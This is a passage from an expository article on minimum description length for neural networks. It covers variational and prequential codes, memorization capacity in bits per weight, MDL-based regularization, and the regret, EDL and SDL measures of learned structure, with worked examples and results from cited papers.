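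The variational code can avoid some of the waste, because a weight that stays at the prior adds no bits. Whether the description length still grows with the size of the network depends on the design. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked this out for Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They constructed a Transformer that can run any program, within limits on time and memory. The program is stored in a row of adjustable input vectors, and the rest of the network interprets it.

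If Alice rounds the vectors to a few values, sends only as many as the program needs, and uses the same weights in every layer, sending a z-bit program takes about z bits plus the logarithm of the available memory. If she sends the whole row instead, the proven bound on the number of bits grows in proportion to the memory, however short the program is. If each layer also has its own weights, the bound grows with the number of layers too.

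### How much a weight can store

Another approach starts from the data and measures how many bits a network has stored about its training examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count a sample as memorized to the extent that having the model shortens the sample's code. But a model may also predict a sample well because it has learned something general. For example, a model that correctly answers a question about 2^100 may have seen the question before or may be able to multiply.

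To separate the two, they use a reference model that stands in for the true source of the data. Unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves on a sample beyond what the reference already saves:

−log2 p_ref(x) + log2 max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)).

If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it. If the trained model needs more bits than the reference model, it has memorized zero bits. The rest of the information that the trained model holds about the sample counts as generalization.

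Random data contains nothing to generalize, so all the saved bits are memorization. Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens (units of text). They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models memorized small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of memorized bits levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 6.86 million weights stored up to 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences.

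Models trained in 16-bit precision stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Training in 32-bit precision raised the average to only 3.83, so almost none of the extra 16 bits per weight were used to store information.

This also limits how far any weight code can compress these models. As with random labels, a model that saves 25.1 million bits on random sequences almost certainly takes about that many bits or more to describe. Four bits per weight would be close to the minimum for a network full of random data, but more than necessary for a network of the same size that had learned little.

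The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is a lower bound, because more training or a better method might store more, and it doesn't hold for every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with another family of Transformers and random labels, and found only 0.78.

When the random data exceed the capacity, the total stays level and the model stores less of each sequence. Morris and colleagues trained models on real text from the web, with duplicates removed. Predictions of new text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each sample separately has to share information between samples, and so picks up general patterns.

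Models trained on the largest datasets could complete passages from their training data about as often as passages outside it, so completing a training passage was not evidence that a model had stored it. If a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens could also store 3.6 bits per weight, it would store only about 0.002 bits per training token on average, though it might still store some passages in full.

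For text, the division between memorization and generalization depends on the reference model. When the reference was a larger model, unintended memorization first rose with the amount of training text and then fell. It fell partly because the small model did worse than the reference on more and more samples, and the formula counts each of those as zero.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

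If short descriptions reflect real structure, minimizing description length in training should produce networks that have learned the rule. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tested this on a simple artificial language. The network that represents the language correctly was an optimum of description length but not of the usual training objectives, even when those included penalties on large weights.

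In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages, including strings of matched brackets and a fragment of English with one noun. They write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 1/10 therefore takes few bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes many although it is smaller. Ordinary penalties depend only on the size of the weights, so a network can store a lot of information in the digits of a small weight with little penalty.

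For each language they took a network that solves the task perfectly, put it into a population of random networks, and let a genetic algorithm alter and select networks under different penalties. Two of the languages show the pattern:

| Penalty | Brackets: network (bits) | Brackets: test loss above optimum | English: network (bits) | English: test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect network, before the search | 113 | 0.0% | 870 | 0.0% |
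| Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 414 | 2.0% |
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 753 | 7.5% | 1,215 | 12.6% |
| L2 (sum of squared weights) | 1,140 | 10.7% | 1,330 | 21.0% |
| None, with a size limit | 353 | 15.1% | 2,625 | 39.4% |

With the other penalties, the search moved away from the perfect networks towards larger ones that fit the training data better and new strings worse. With description length, the search kept the bracket network and cut the English one by more than half. The smaller English network isn't quite correct, because it gives probability zero to some symbol that can occur in the test strings. Its test loss would be infinite if Abudy and colleagues hadn't adjusted for such cases. But it fits the training data as well as the perfect network does and takes 456 fewer bits, so it has the shorter description length on those data despite the error.

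Abudy and colleagues couldn't use gradient descent, the usual training method, because it needs an objective that changes smoothly, and a fraction's length in bits doesn't. They used a genetic search instead, which ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per network and was given a correct solution to start from. The experiments so far show which networks score better on the objective, but not that a search could find them without that starting point. An earlier search by Lan and colleagues failed to find a network for strings with two kinds of brackets.

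Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used gradient descent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They trained a separate network with 76,000 weights on each puzzle alone and solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. A standard network trained on the same data solved 0.75%. Like the variational code, their objective adds a KL term to the number of bits needed to encode the known grids, but the KL term applies to the network's random input, and the objective doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights. They also built the puzzles' symmetries into the network's design, so it is hard to credit the result to description length alone.

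Shaw and colleagues trained Transformers with a variational code, which included the bits needed to describe the weights in the training objective. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. When training started from a solution they had constructed by hand, the final weights took 870 bits and the network was perfectly accurate, even on strings longer than those in the training set. When training started from random weights, the network also got every training example right, but its weights took 2.8 million bits and it was right on only 60.4% of longer strings. Training without counting the bits for the weights gave 56.4% accuracy on longer strings.

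The objective strongly favoured the right solution, but gradient descent missed it by a factor of more than 3,000. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network with the same problem. Their prior was made of several Gaussians that can move during training. Each can settle tightly around a common weight value, so that sending that value takes few bits. The Gaussians were narrow and separate in the hand-built solution, but from a random start they merged into a single hump, so precise weights took many bits to send.

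## How does prequential coding charge for a model without sending it?

Bob doesn't have the labels at the start, but he receives them as Alice sends her message, so he can train a network on the ones he has. Once he has decoded the first hundred, he can train on those, and if he follows the same procedure as Alice, he gets the same network she does. Alice can then use that network to encode the next label, and Bob can use it to decode that label. The prequential code continues this way until Bob has all the labels, so Alice never needs to send the network's weights.

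### Encode, reveal, retrain

Bob has to reproduce Alice's training exactly. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the two agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its starting weights, and the training algorithm with all its settings. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so Blier and Ollivier have Alice send a random seed first, which lets both generate the same random numbers. Alice and Bob also need a fixed rule for when to stop training.

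For each label, they go through four steps:

1. Alice and Bob each run their copy of the network on the next input and get a probability for every possible label.
2. Alice encodes the correct label using those probabilities. If the network gave it probability p, this takes −log2 p bits.
3. Bob decodes the label using the same probabilities.
4. Both add the label to their training data and train the network again.

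If θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 labels, the code length is

L = −Σ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) bits,

with the sum running over all n examples. This looks like the cross-entropy loss of a trained network, except that the weights change from one term to the next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a simple version in which each label leads to one update of the weights.

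Alice has to encode each label before she trains on it. If she trained on it first, the network might give it a probability close to 1, but Bob would need the label to build that network. Memorizing a label therefore can't shorten the code for that label, only the codes for later labels that are related to it.

Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole sequence of labels. These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible sequences, so the code satisfies the Kraft inequality and the counting argument about random labels applies. Whatever network and training procedure Alice and Bob choose, they will almost certainly save no more than a few bits on random labels.

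*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) points out that once Bob has the last label, he can train on the full set and get Alice's final network without her sending any more bits. The message must therefore contain a description of the network, even though Alice used every bit of it to encode labels.

### How the labels pay for a rule

Suppose one of the 2^30 rules on the list predicts all 1,000 labels correctly. In the two-part code, Alice names that rule in 30 bits.

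In the prequential code, she and Bob start with the whole list and let the rules vote. The probability of a label is the share of the remaining rules that predict it. After each label, they cross out the rules that got it wrong. If S₀ rules were on the list at the start and Sᵢ remain after label i, then label i took log2(Sᵢ₋₁/Sᵢ) bits. When we add these up, everything between the first and last terms cancels:

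log2(S₀/S₁) + log2(S₁/S₂) + … + log2(Sₙ₋₁/Sₙ) = 30 − log2 Sₙ.

If only one rule remains at the end, the total is 30 bits, the same as for naming the rule directly. When each label eliminates about half the remaining rules, Alice uses roughly one bit for each of the first 30 labels and almost none for the rest. Bob works out the rule from the early labels, so the bits that encode them also convey the rule.

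A network has too many possible weight settings to list. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) distinguishes two ways of making the predictions. A Bayesian mixture code averages the predictions of all settings, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier data, like the vote among the rules. A plug-in code predicts with a single setting, found by training. Prequential codes for neural networks are usually plug-in codes, so the 30-bit calculation doesn't carry over exactly. But if a network needs many examples before it predicts well, the early labels still take many bits to encode.

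### Three learners on 1,024 labels

Suppose a learner gets 1,024 binary labels, which take 1,024 bits with the uniform code. It guesses the first 16, giving each possible label probability 1/2. By then it has found the rule behind them, and it gives every later label probability 0.99. The message takes

16 + 1,008 × (−log2 0.99) = 16 + 14.6 = 30.6 bits.

(The learner avoids probability 1 because a single mistake would then take infinitely many bits. With 0.99, a mistake takes 6.6.)

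If this learner were replaced with a lookup table and no input ever repeated, the table would store every label it had seen but would still have to guess the next one. Each of the 1,024 labels would take one bit, as with the uniform code. By the end, the table would reproduce the training labels perfectly, as the rule does, but its message would be 33 times as long.

The same table does much better if there are only 64 different inputs, each of which appears 16 times with the same label. It guesses on the first appearance and gives the stored label probability 0.99 on the other 15:

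64 + 960 × (−log2 0.99) = 64 + 13.9 = 77.9 bits.

So storing answers compresses the labels when inputs recur. The same input always gets the same label, and a table is enough to exploit this regularity. The compression is consistent with the counting argument, because labels that depend only on the input can form no more than 2^64 sequences here, and a two-part code could send the table in 64 bits. But the table would have no label for a 65th input, so we would have to guess again. A rule that took 64 labels to learn would also give a message of 77.9 bits, so we can't tell from the code length alone whether we have a table or a rule.

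Real datasets often contain recurring inputs. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, imagine a photo collection that contains at least three near-copies of every picture. If we randomly set aside a tenth of it for testing, almost every test picture has a copy in the training data, so a model that only memorizes scores almost perfectly on the test but fails on new photos. They argue that prequential coding avoids this problem because such a model can't predict the label of the first copy of each picture.

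The memorizer gains nothing over the uniform code on the first copy of each example, but it can encode the labels of later copies in very few bits. With binary labels and exactly three copies, it averages about 0.34 bits per label, a third of the uniform code. Prequential code length is much harder to distort this way than test-set performance, but the duplicates still make the memorizer's code shorter.

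Most networks presumably learn some rules and store some exceptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 20 exceptions, a network that knows the rule might give its predictions probability 0.98. Each label that follows the rule then takes 0.03 bits, and each exception takes 5.6 bits. The network can store an exception in its weights after seeing it, but this saves bits only if the same input, or one like it, comes up again.

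### Prequential code lengths on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier's best network for MNIST had eight convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an image. It encoded the 60,000 labels in 4.10 kbits, or 0.07 bits per label, which is 2% of the uniform code's 199 kbits. On CIFAR-10, a larger network of the VGG type encoded the labels in 45.3 kbits, or 0.9 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for the uniform code. After training on all the data, the two networks reached test accuracies of 99.5% and 93.3%.

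The variational code took more than five times as many bits as the prequential code for MNIST and about twice as many for CIFAR-10, even though the prequential code used ordinary training.

This seems to be because the prequential code never has to describe how precise each weight is. The length of Alice's message depends only on the network's uncertainty and mistakes on the next labels, so she can use whatever network and training method predict best. Blier and Ollivier used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. For example, a mirrored picture of a horse still shows a horse. This knowledge about images adds nothing to the message, because it is part of the training procedure Alice and Bob agreed on in advance. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and predicted worse.

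He and Lin's experiments suggest another disadvantage of codes with a prior over the weights. They encoded the MNIST images themselves, one digit class after another, with a network that generates images. Their approximate Bayesian mixture code started out much longer than the plug-in code and only gradually closed the gap. It worked well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1, and it was shortest when they left the prior out. The prior probably can't explain the whole gap, however, since changing it made little difference to Blier and Ollivier's label codes.

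### The classical cost of a parameter

Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a gap. For a family with d adjustable numbers, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all take about

n H(Y|X) + (d/2) log2 n bits

under certain conditions. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in a label once the input is known, so the second term is the cost of learning the d numbers.

We can see where this term comes from by encoding the tosses of a bent coin. After i tosses, the average squared error of the estimated probability of heads is proportional to 1/i. Encoding the next toss with this estimate takes about 1/(2i) more nats than encoding it with the true probability. Adding up 1/i over n tosses gives roughly ln n, so the total excess is about ½ ln n nats, or ½ log2 n bits. For 10,000 tosses, that is 6.6 bits. Each additional parameter adds the same amount.

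For a network with a million weights and the 50,000 training examples of CIFAR-10, the term comes to

500,000 × log2 50,000 = 7.8 million bits,

or 47 times the uniform code. The VGG network that took 45.3 kbits belongs to a family of designs with many more than a million weights.

The formula fails because its conditions don't hold. It assumes that the data come from some member of the family, that different parameter values give different distributions, that training doesn't reduce the effective number of parameters below d, and that each prediction uses the best-fitting parameters so far. Blier and Ollivier say that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions about the model. Dropout and early stopping also keep training from reaching the best fit. The formula also applies only when there are many more examples than parameters, so it doesn't cover a network with more weights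 than examples.

Bornschein and colleagues' results show no sign of a cost for each weight. Narrowing a VGG network worsened its predictions on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the data set, throughout the sequence, even at the start, where a small network should have the advantage. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the extra depth of a 101-layer network also helped from the start.

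### Sending labels in blocks

Retraining after every label is too slow for a real network. With 50,000 labels, Alice would have to train almost 50,000 networks, and a single pass over the data for each of them would process 1.25 billion examples. Researchers therefore retrain only at certain points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n and encode all the labels up to the next point with the same network:

L = t₁ log2 K − Σ_s Σ_i log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ_{t_s}).

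The uniform code encodes the first t₁ labels. The outer sum runs over the later blocks, from s = 1 to S − 1, and the inner sum runs over the labels in each block, from i = t_s + 1 to t_{s+1}. For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10 labels and then each time the number of labels doubled, up to 40,960. This takes 13 training runs, which together process only 81,910 examples if each makes one pass over its data.

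Bob can still decode the labels when they are sent in blocks, so this gives a valid code length. It is usually longer than if they retrained after every label, because the network that encodes the end of a block hasn't learned from the beginning of it. Suppose the excess code length of label i falls as 1/i. A block from t to 2t then adds t × 1/t = 1 unit of excess, whereas retraining after every label would add ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Doubling the data each time therefore increases the excess by 44%. If each block ends at 1.1 times its starting point, the increase is only 5%, but Alice has to train about seven times as many networks. If the excess falls more slowly, as 1/√i, doubling increases it by 21%.

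Marty and colleagues also use exponentially growing blocks. They explain that the loss usually changes with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the retraining points should be close together early and can be far apart later. Yang and colleagues use 40 growing blocks.

Marty and colleagues start each network from new random weights, while Yang and colleagues continue from the previous network's weights, which is called a warm start. Warm starts save computing time, but a network trained first on part of the data and then on all of it often predicts new examples less well than one trained on all of it from the start, even if all the data come from the same source. A code length computed with warm starts may therefore include bits caused by this training problem rather than by the difficulty of the task.

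### The order of the data

The prequential code length also depends on the order of the examples. Few data sets have a natural order. Rissanen suggested using whichever order gives the shortest code, according to Grünwald and de Rooij's *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*.

If Alice chooses the order of the examples by looking at the labels, she has to send Bob that order as well, because he needs to know which input each label belongs to. There are 1,024! ways to order 1,024 examples, so specifying one takes 8,769 bits, far more than the 1,024 bits for the labels. Alice can avoid sending the order by using one that Bob can work out from the inputs alone, or a random one generated from a shared seed.

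Bornschein and colleagues shuffled each standard data set once and then kept the order fixed. On shuffled data, revisiting all earlier examples about equally often gave the shortest codes. But the order can carry information when the data change over time. They also tested a network on predicting where each of about 37 million photographs was taken, with the photographs in chronological order. The network did much better when it revisited recent examples more often than old ones.

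### Overconfident predictions

A network that has trained on only a few examples tends to be overconfident, which can greatly increase the code length. Suppose a network predicts binary labels correctly 80% of the time. If it gives its predictions probability 0.8, a label takes 0.72 bits on average. If it gives them probability 0.99, the average is 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit needed when guessing with equal probabilities. The network has found the same regularity in both cases.

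In an extreme case described by Grünwald and de Rooij, the first toss of a coin comes up tails, so the best-fitting model is a coin that always lands tails. Heads then has a probability of zero, and if the second toss comes up heads, the code length is infinite. They avoid this by starting with an imaginary outcome, which keeps the estimate away from zero. Another solution is to use a fixed code until both sides have come up. The uniform code for the first block of labels has a similar purpose.

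For networks, Bornschein and colleagues use a correction called temperature calibration. The network computes a score for each label before turning the scores into probabilities, and the correction multiplies all the scores by one adjustable number. A smaller number brings the probabilities closer together without changing which label is most probable. When Bornschein and colleagues train networks from scratch, they fit this number on a tenth of the labels already sent.

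One proposal for networks that learn continuously is forward calibration. Each new batch of labels is first added to the code length, then used to adjust the calibration number, and then used to train the weights. Calibration therefore uses labels that the weights haven't been trained on, so no data need to be set aside.

### Catching up and switching

A powerful model can predict worse than a simple one at first and better later. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates this with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and another predicts it from the previous two. The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its code is roughly 40,000 bits shorter. After that, the two-character model predicts better, but its total code length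 remains longer until about character 310,000.

They call this the catch-up phenomenon. It also affects Bayesian averages of the two models, which weight each model by how well it has predicted the whole text so far. The average behaves like the simpler model until character 310,000, although the more complex model has predicted better since character 100,000.

The solution is to switch models partway through. Alice could use the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the two-character model after that. Naming one of 310,000 possible switching points takes about 18 bits, and by character 310,000 the switch has saved about 40,000 bits. Van Erven and colleagues' switch distribution averages over all sequences of models and switching points, so Alice doesn't have to choose the point in advance.

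Blier and Ollivier ran into the same problem with their VGG network on CIFAR-10. It used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but the whole message didn't become shorter than the uniform code until 5,000. They then let Alice choose the best of four predictors for each block: the uniform code, a small convolutional network, and the VGG network trained in two ways. Alice chooses using labels that Bob doesn't have yet, so she has to send him each choice, which takes at most 26 bits for 13 blocks and four predictors. The code length fell from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits.

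Switching between different stopping times of a single network worked almost as well, at 34.9 kbits. Early in the sequence, Alice can use a network that has hardly trained and whose predictions are still uncertain, and later she can let it train for longer. On MNIST, neither kind of switching made much difference, and both gave 4.05 kbits.

Almost a quarter of the original CIFAR-10 code length came from a poor predictor at the start. The final network and its test accuracy were the same with and without switching. A prequential code length is therefore an upper limit that depends on how well the learner is set up, and a long code may only mean that the early predictions were bad.

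Some of the code length from the early examples is informative, though. Bornschein and colleagues made coloured images by placing one MNIST digit in the red channel, another in green and a third in blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. They trained some networks on the red channel alone and others on two or all three channels. After 100,000 examples, tests on new images gave no clear reason to prefer any of them, but the prequential code was about 430 bits shorter for the network that saw only red. Most of this difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, when the other networks were still learning to ignore the green and blue digits.

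### Plug-in codes when the model is wrong

A plug-in code has a further weakness if no member of the model family matches the source of the data. Grünwald and de Rooij analysed this for families with one adjustable number. An example is the Poisson family, which describes counts and whose variance always equals its mean. They assume that each prediction comes from the best-fitting member so far, apart from the small correction at the start. Compared with the best single member of the family, the expected excess is then about

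½ × (variance of the data / variance of the best member) × log2 n bits.

If the model is right, the variances are equal and the excess is the classical ½ log2 n bits. Suppose instead that the counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. The best Poisson distribution has a variance of only 4, so the excess is three times as large, about 20 bits for 10,000 counts instead of 6.6. If every count is exactly 4, the data have no variance, and the excess stops growing after the first count.

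The ratio appears because the estimate varies more when the data are more scattered, while the model's own variance determines how many extra bits each error in the estimate adds. The overhead of the two-part and Bayesian codes stays at about ½ log2 n bits whether or not the model is right.

This matters when we use code lengths to choose between models. If we are choosing between the Poisson family and another family of count distributions, at least one is usually wrong, and the plug-in code distorts the code length for a wrong family. Grünwald and de Rooij report that in their experiments, the error rate of this choice fell more slowly with more data under the plug-in code than under other codes.

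A better way of estimating the parameter doesn't solve the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, proved that any plug-in code can have this excess if each prediction comes from a single member of the family. Coin tosses are an exception, because the family of bent coins already includes every possible source of independent tosses. Predicting with a distribution slightly outside the family does solve the problem. For bell curves of fixed width, the Bayesian average is such a distribution. It is slightly wider than any member of the family, by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. Grünwald and Kotłowski's "slightly squashed" estimator makes a similar change to other families and brings the excess back to about ½ log2 n.

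These theorems cover only one-parameter families, so we can't use them to calculate how many bits a network wastes. But predictions from a single setting of a network's weights also don't account for the uncertainty about those weights, and calibration presumably corrects part of this.

### Cheaper estimates

Training a new network for every block still takes a lot of computation, so Bornschein and colleagues looked for ways to get a good estimate with less. They compared three main approaches: training from scratch at each block, continuing from the previous network at each block, and updating one network continuously as new labels arrive. In the continuous version, the network also keeps training on earlier examples, a technique called replay, so that it doesn't forget them.

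Drawing earlier examples at random is slow if the data are too large for a computer's working memory. The researchers therefore keep bookmarks in the data, typically 25 to 100, and the computer reads forward in order from each one. Whenever the network moves on to a new example, it also trains on the next example at each bookmark. After t examples, each bookmark jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to come up.

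They ran each method with up to 250 random choices of settings. Continuous training with replay gave the shortest codes over a wide range of computing budgets. The exception was CIFAR-100 with a large budget, where training from scratch won, probably because of the warm-start problem. Converted from nats, their best results compare with earlier ones as follows:

| Data set | Uniform code (kbits) | Earlier prequential code (kbits) | Bornschein and colleagues (kbits) |
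|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.10 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | – | 125.5 |
| ImageNet | 12,770 | 4,790 | 2,780 |

The CIFAR-10 code is also shorter than the 34.6-kbit code that Blier and Ollivier obtained by switching. The best CIFAR-10 run took about 5.9 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, compared with 8.0 × 10^15 for the best ordinary training run of the same network. Measuring the code length therefore needs no more computation than training the network once.

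Replay seems to explain the reduction in computation more than the shorter codes. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the VGG network's code was 46.7 kbits long without three additional techniques, about the same as Blier and Ollivier's. Rescaling the weights of the convolutional layers in a standard way saved 8.5 kbits. Forward calibration saved 0.9, and label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less certain answers, saved 0.4. All three together shortened the code to 33.6 kbits.

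The code length can be estimated with even less computation if the network sees each example only once, as language models do with much of their training text. The training software normally computes the loss on each batch before the network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues point out that these are the losses the prequential code requires, so the area under the loss curve of a finished run gives the code length without further training. This amounts to a code with very small blocks. If the run goes through the data several times, only the first pass counts, because Bob already has the labels after that.

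But the loss curve may overstate how many bits the data require. Most training runs take large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the smaller steps improve the predictions. A network halfway through training is therefore usually worse than one that has finished training on the same half of the data. Bornschein and colleagues left such schedules out of their experiments because it isn't obvious how to use them when new data keep arriving.

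## Which part of the prequential code counts as learned structure?

Some of the bits in a prequential code are needed only because the network hasn't learned the task yet. Alice would need the rest even with a perfect network, because some labels are noisy or ambiguous. To measure how much the network has learned, we have to subtract this second group, and researchers disagree about how to estimate its size.

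### One code length, three baselines

Suppose a rule determines 10,000 binary labels, but someone has then flipped each label with probability 0.1. A network that knows the rule gives its predictions probability 0.9, and a label takes

0.1 log2(1/0.1) + 0.9 log2(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits

on average, or 4,690 bits for all of them. Suppose also that learning the rule adds 500 bits. That is what a network would waste by guessing the first 940 labels, since each guess takes 1 bit instead of 0.469. The prequential code length is then about 5,190 bits.

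Because Alice and Bob can keep training after the last label, the same message can lead to quite different final networks. If L_preq is the prequential code length, the candidates for the learned part are

regret = L_preq − n × L_train,

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test,

SDL = L_preq − n × L*.

L_train is the final network's average loss on the training labels, and L_test is its average loss on held-out data. L* is the lowest expected loss any network of the chosen design can reach. EDL stands for excess description length and SDL for surplus description length.

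| Bits left after subtraction | Final network knows only the rule | It also stores the training labels, with no effect on new inputs | It stores the labels, and held-out loss rises to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 500 | 5,190 | 5,190 |
| EDL | 500 | 500 | −810 |
| SDL | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Storing the labels reduces the training loss to zero, so the regret equals the whole code length, although the network has learned nothing more about the rule. Yang and colleagues prefer regret because it needs no held-out data, and they prove that under certain conditions it limits the description length of the trained weights. Regret should include the stored labels for that purpose, because they also take up room in the weights. But it doesn't measure how much of the 5,190 bits is structure.

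The stored labels don't count toward EDL as long as they don't affect predictions for new inputs. If they do affect those predictions, EDL can be negative. Alice's message used 0.519 bits per label on average, so any final network with a held-out loss above 0.519 has a negative EDL. A negative value can't be an amount of information, and only means that the final network predicts new labels worse than the earlier networks did on average.

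SDL is the same in all the columns because it doesn't depend on the final network. If a learner never finds the rule and guesses every label, its message takes 10,000 bits and its regret and EDL are zero, but its SDL is still 5,310 bits. SDL counts the bits lost through not knowing the rule, whether or not the learner ever finds it.

The measures differ by simple amounts:

regret = EDL + n × (L_test − L_train),

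SDL = EDL + n × (L_test − L*).

So EDL can't exceed SDL except through sampling error, which may be large. Among 10,000 labels, the number of flipped labels typically varies by about 30, and each adds 3.17 bits more to the code length than an unflipped label, so the code length varies by about 95 bits. If we estimate the held-out loss from 1,000 labels, multiplying it by 10,000 adds a further error of about 300 bits, which is large for a quantity of 500 bits. Regret avoids most of this error when the network hasn't stored the labels, because the same flipped labels appear in both terms and cancel.

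None of these differences between code lengths is the length of a message from which Bob could decode the network by itself.

### SDL and the size of the data set

SDL comes from research on representations, the numbers that a network computes from its input and passes on to later layers. To compare representations, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on each one and see which representation gives the shortest prequential code for the labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the result can depend on the number of labeled examples.

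They illustrate this with strings of bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the string itself. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that uses the copy needs 0.469 bits per label from the start and never improves. A probe that uses the string has to guess about 1,000 labels, but it can then find the secret positions by solving a system of linear equations and predict every later label correctly.

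With 1,000 labels, the noisy copy scores better, at 469 bits against 1,000 for the string. With 10,000 labels, the string scores better, at 1,000 bits against 4,690 for the noisy copy. The ranking reverses at about 2,130 labels, although neither representation has changed.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the quality of the predictor instead of the number of labels. Their definition is

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

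where L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples, and ε is a loss that the user regards as good enough. The sum runs over an endless stream of examples, and examples on which the probe already does better than ε add nothing. Whitney and colleagues first give a version with the true entropy of the labels in place of ε, but that entropy is rarely known. They suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε.

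For the 10,000 noisy labels and ε = 0.5, a learner that guesses the first 940 labels and then predicts using the rule has an SDL of 470 bits. With ε = 0.4, the SDL is infinite because no network can achieve an expected loss below 0.469 bits per label.

Whitney and colleagues found the same reversals in real data. They trained probes to recognize MNIST digits from the raw pixels, from the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from an eight-number summary produced by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Converted from nats, the results were:

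| Representation | Code length, 60 labels (bits) | Code length, 31,936 labels (bits) | SDL with ε = 0.14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 177 | 3,124 | 376 |
| Pixels | 213 | 7,216 | 2,650 |
| VAE | 135 | 7,067 | more than 2,460 |

The VAE is best with 60 labels and the CIFAR-10 network is best with about 32,000. With 60 labels, no probe has reached the required loss, so the SDL calculation gives only lower bounds, which at least shows the user that it is too early to choose. With 31,936 labels, the VAE still has a shorter code than the pixels because the total includes its early advantage, although it now predicts new digits worse (0.19 bits per label against 0.14). SDL can't yet rank the VAE and the pixels either, because the VAE's probe hasn't reached the required loss and may never do so.

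They also compared layers of ELMo, a language network, by how well probes could identify parts of speech. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples (1,276 bits against 1,456 for the layer above it) but the longest with 474,838 examples (133 kbits against 76). SDL was lower for the middle layer, at 4.0 kbits, than for the top layer, at 10.2.

The reversals aren't errors in the prequential code, since the VAE is probably the better choice for someone who will only ever have 60 labeled digits. The reversals become misleading when we treat the code length as a fixed property of the representation.

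SDL depends on ε instead of n, and changing ε can also reverse the order. In the 1,000-bit example, if ε = 0.1, the string has an SDL of 900 bits and the noisy copy has an infinite SDL. If ε = 0.5, the string's SDL is 500 bits and the noisy copy's is almost zero. Whitney and colleagues would reply that the user now chooses openly what counts as success, whereas before it was determined by accident, by the size of the data set. That seems right, but it means that SDL measures how many surplus bits it takes to reach a chosen standard, not how much structure the data contains.

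### When EDL can be negative

For most fine-tuning data sets, nobody knows L*, and there are too few examples to approach it. EDL instead uses the final network's held-out loss, which anyone can measure.

They prove that EDL is non-negative on average if all examples are independent draws from the same source and the training is "population-monotonic", meaning that no update increases the expected loss on new data. The proof is short. When the network encodes a label, it hasn't trained on that label, so the expected number of bits equals its expected loss on any new example. If L(θ) is that loss for weights θ, and θ* stands for the final weights, then

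expected EDL = Σ E[L(θᵢ₋₁) − L(θ*)].

If training never makes the network worse on new data, no term in this sum is negative.

The researchers call the condition mild, and it may be for a single pass through the data. But it also applies to any training after Bob has received the last label, which is when networks tend to overfit. In the noisy-label example, the network with a held-out loss of 0.60 violates it. The researchers recommend measuring EDL when the network does best on validation data, which would bring the example's EDL back to about 500 bits. That figure describes the network we should have kept. If someone deploys the later, overfitted network instead, the figure doesn't include the labels it has stored.

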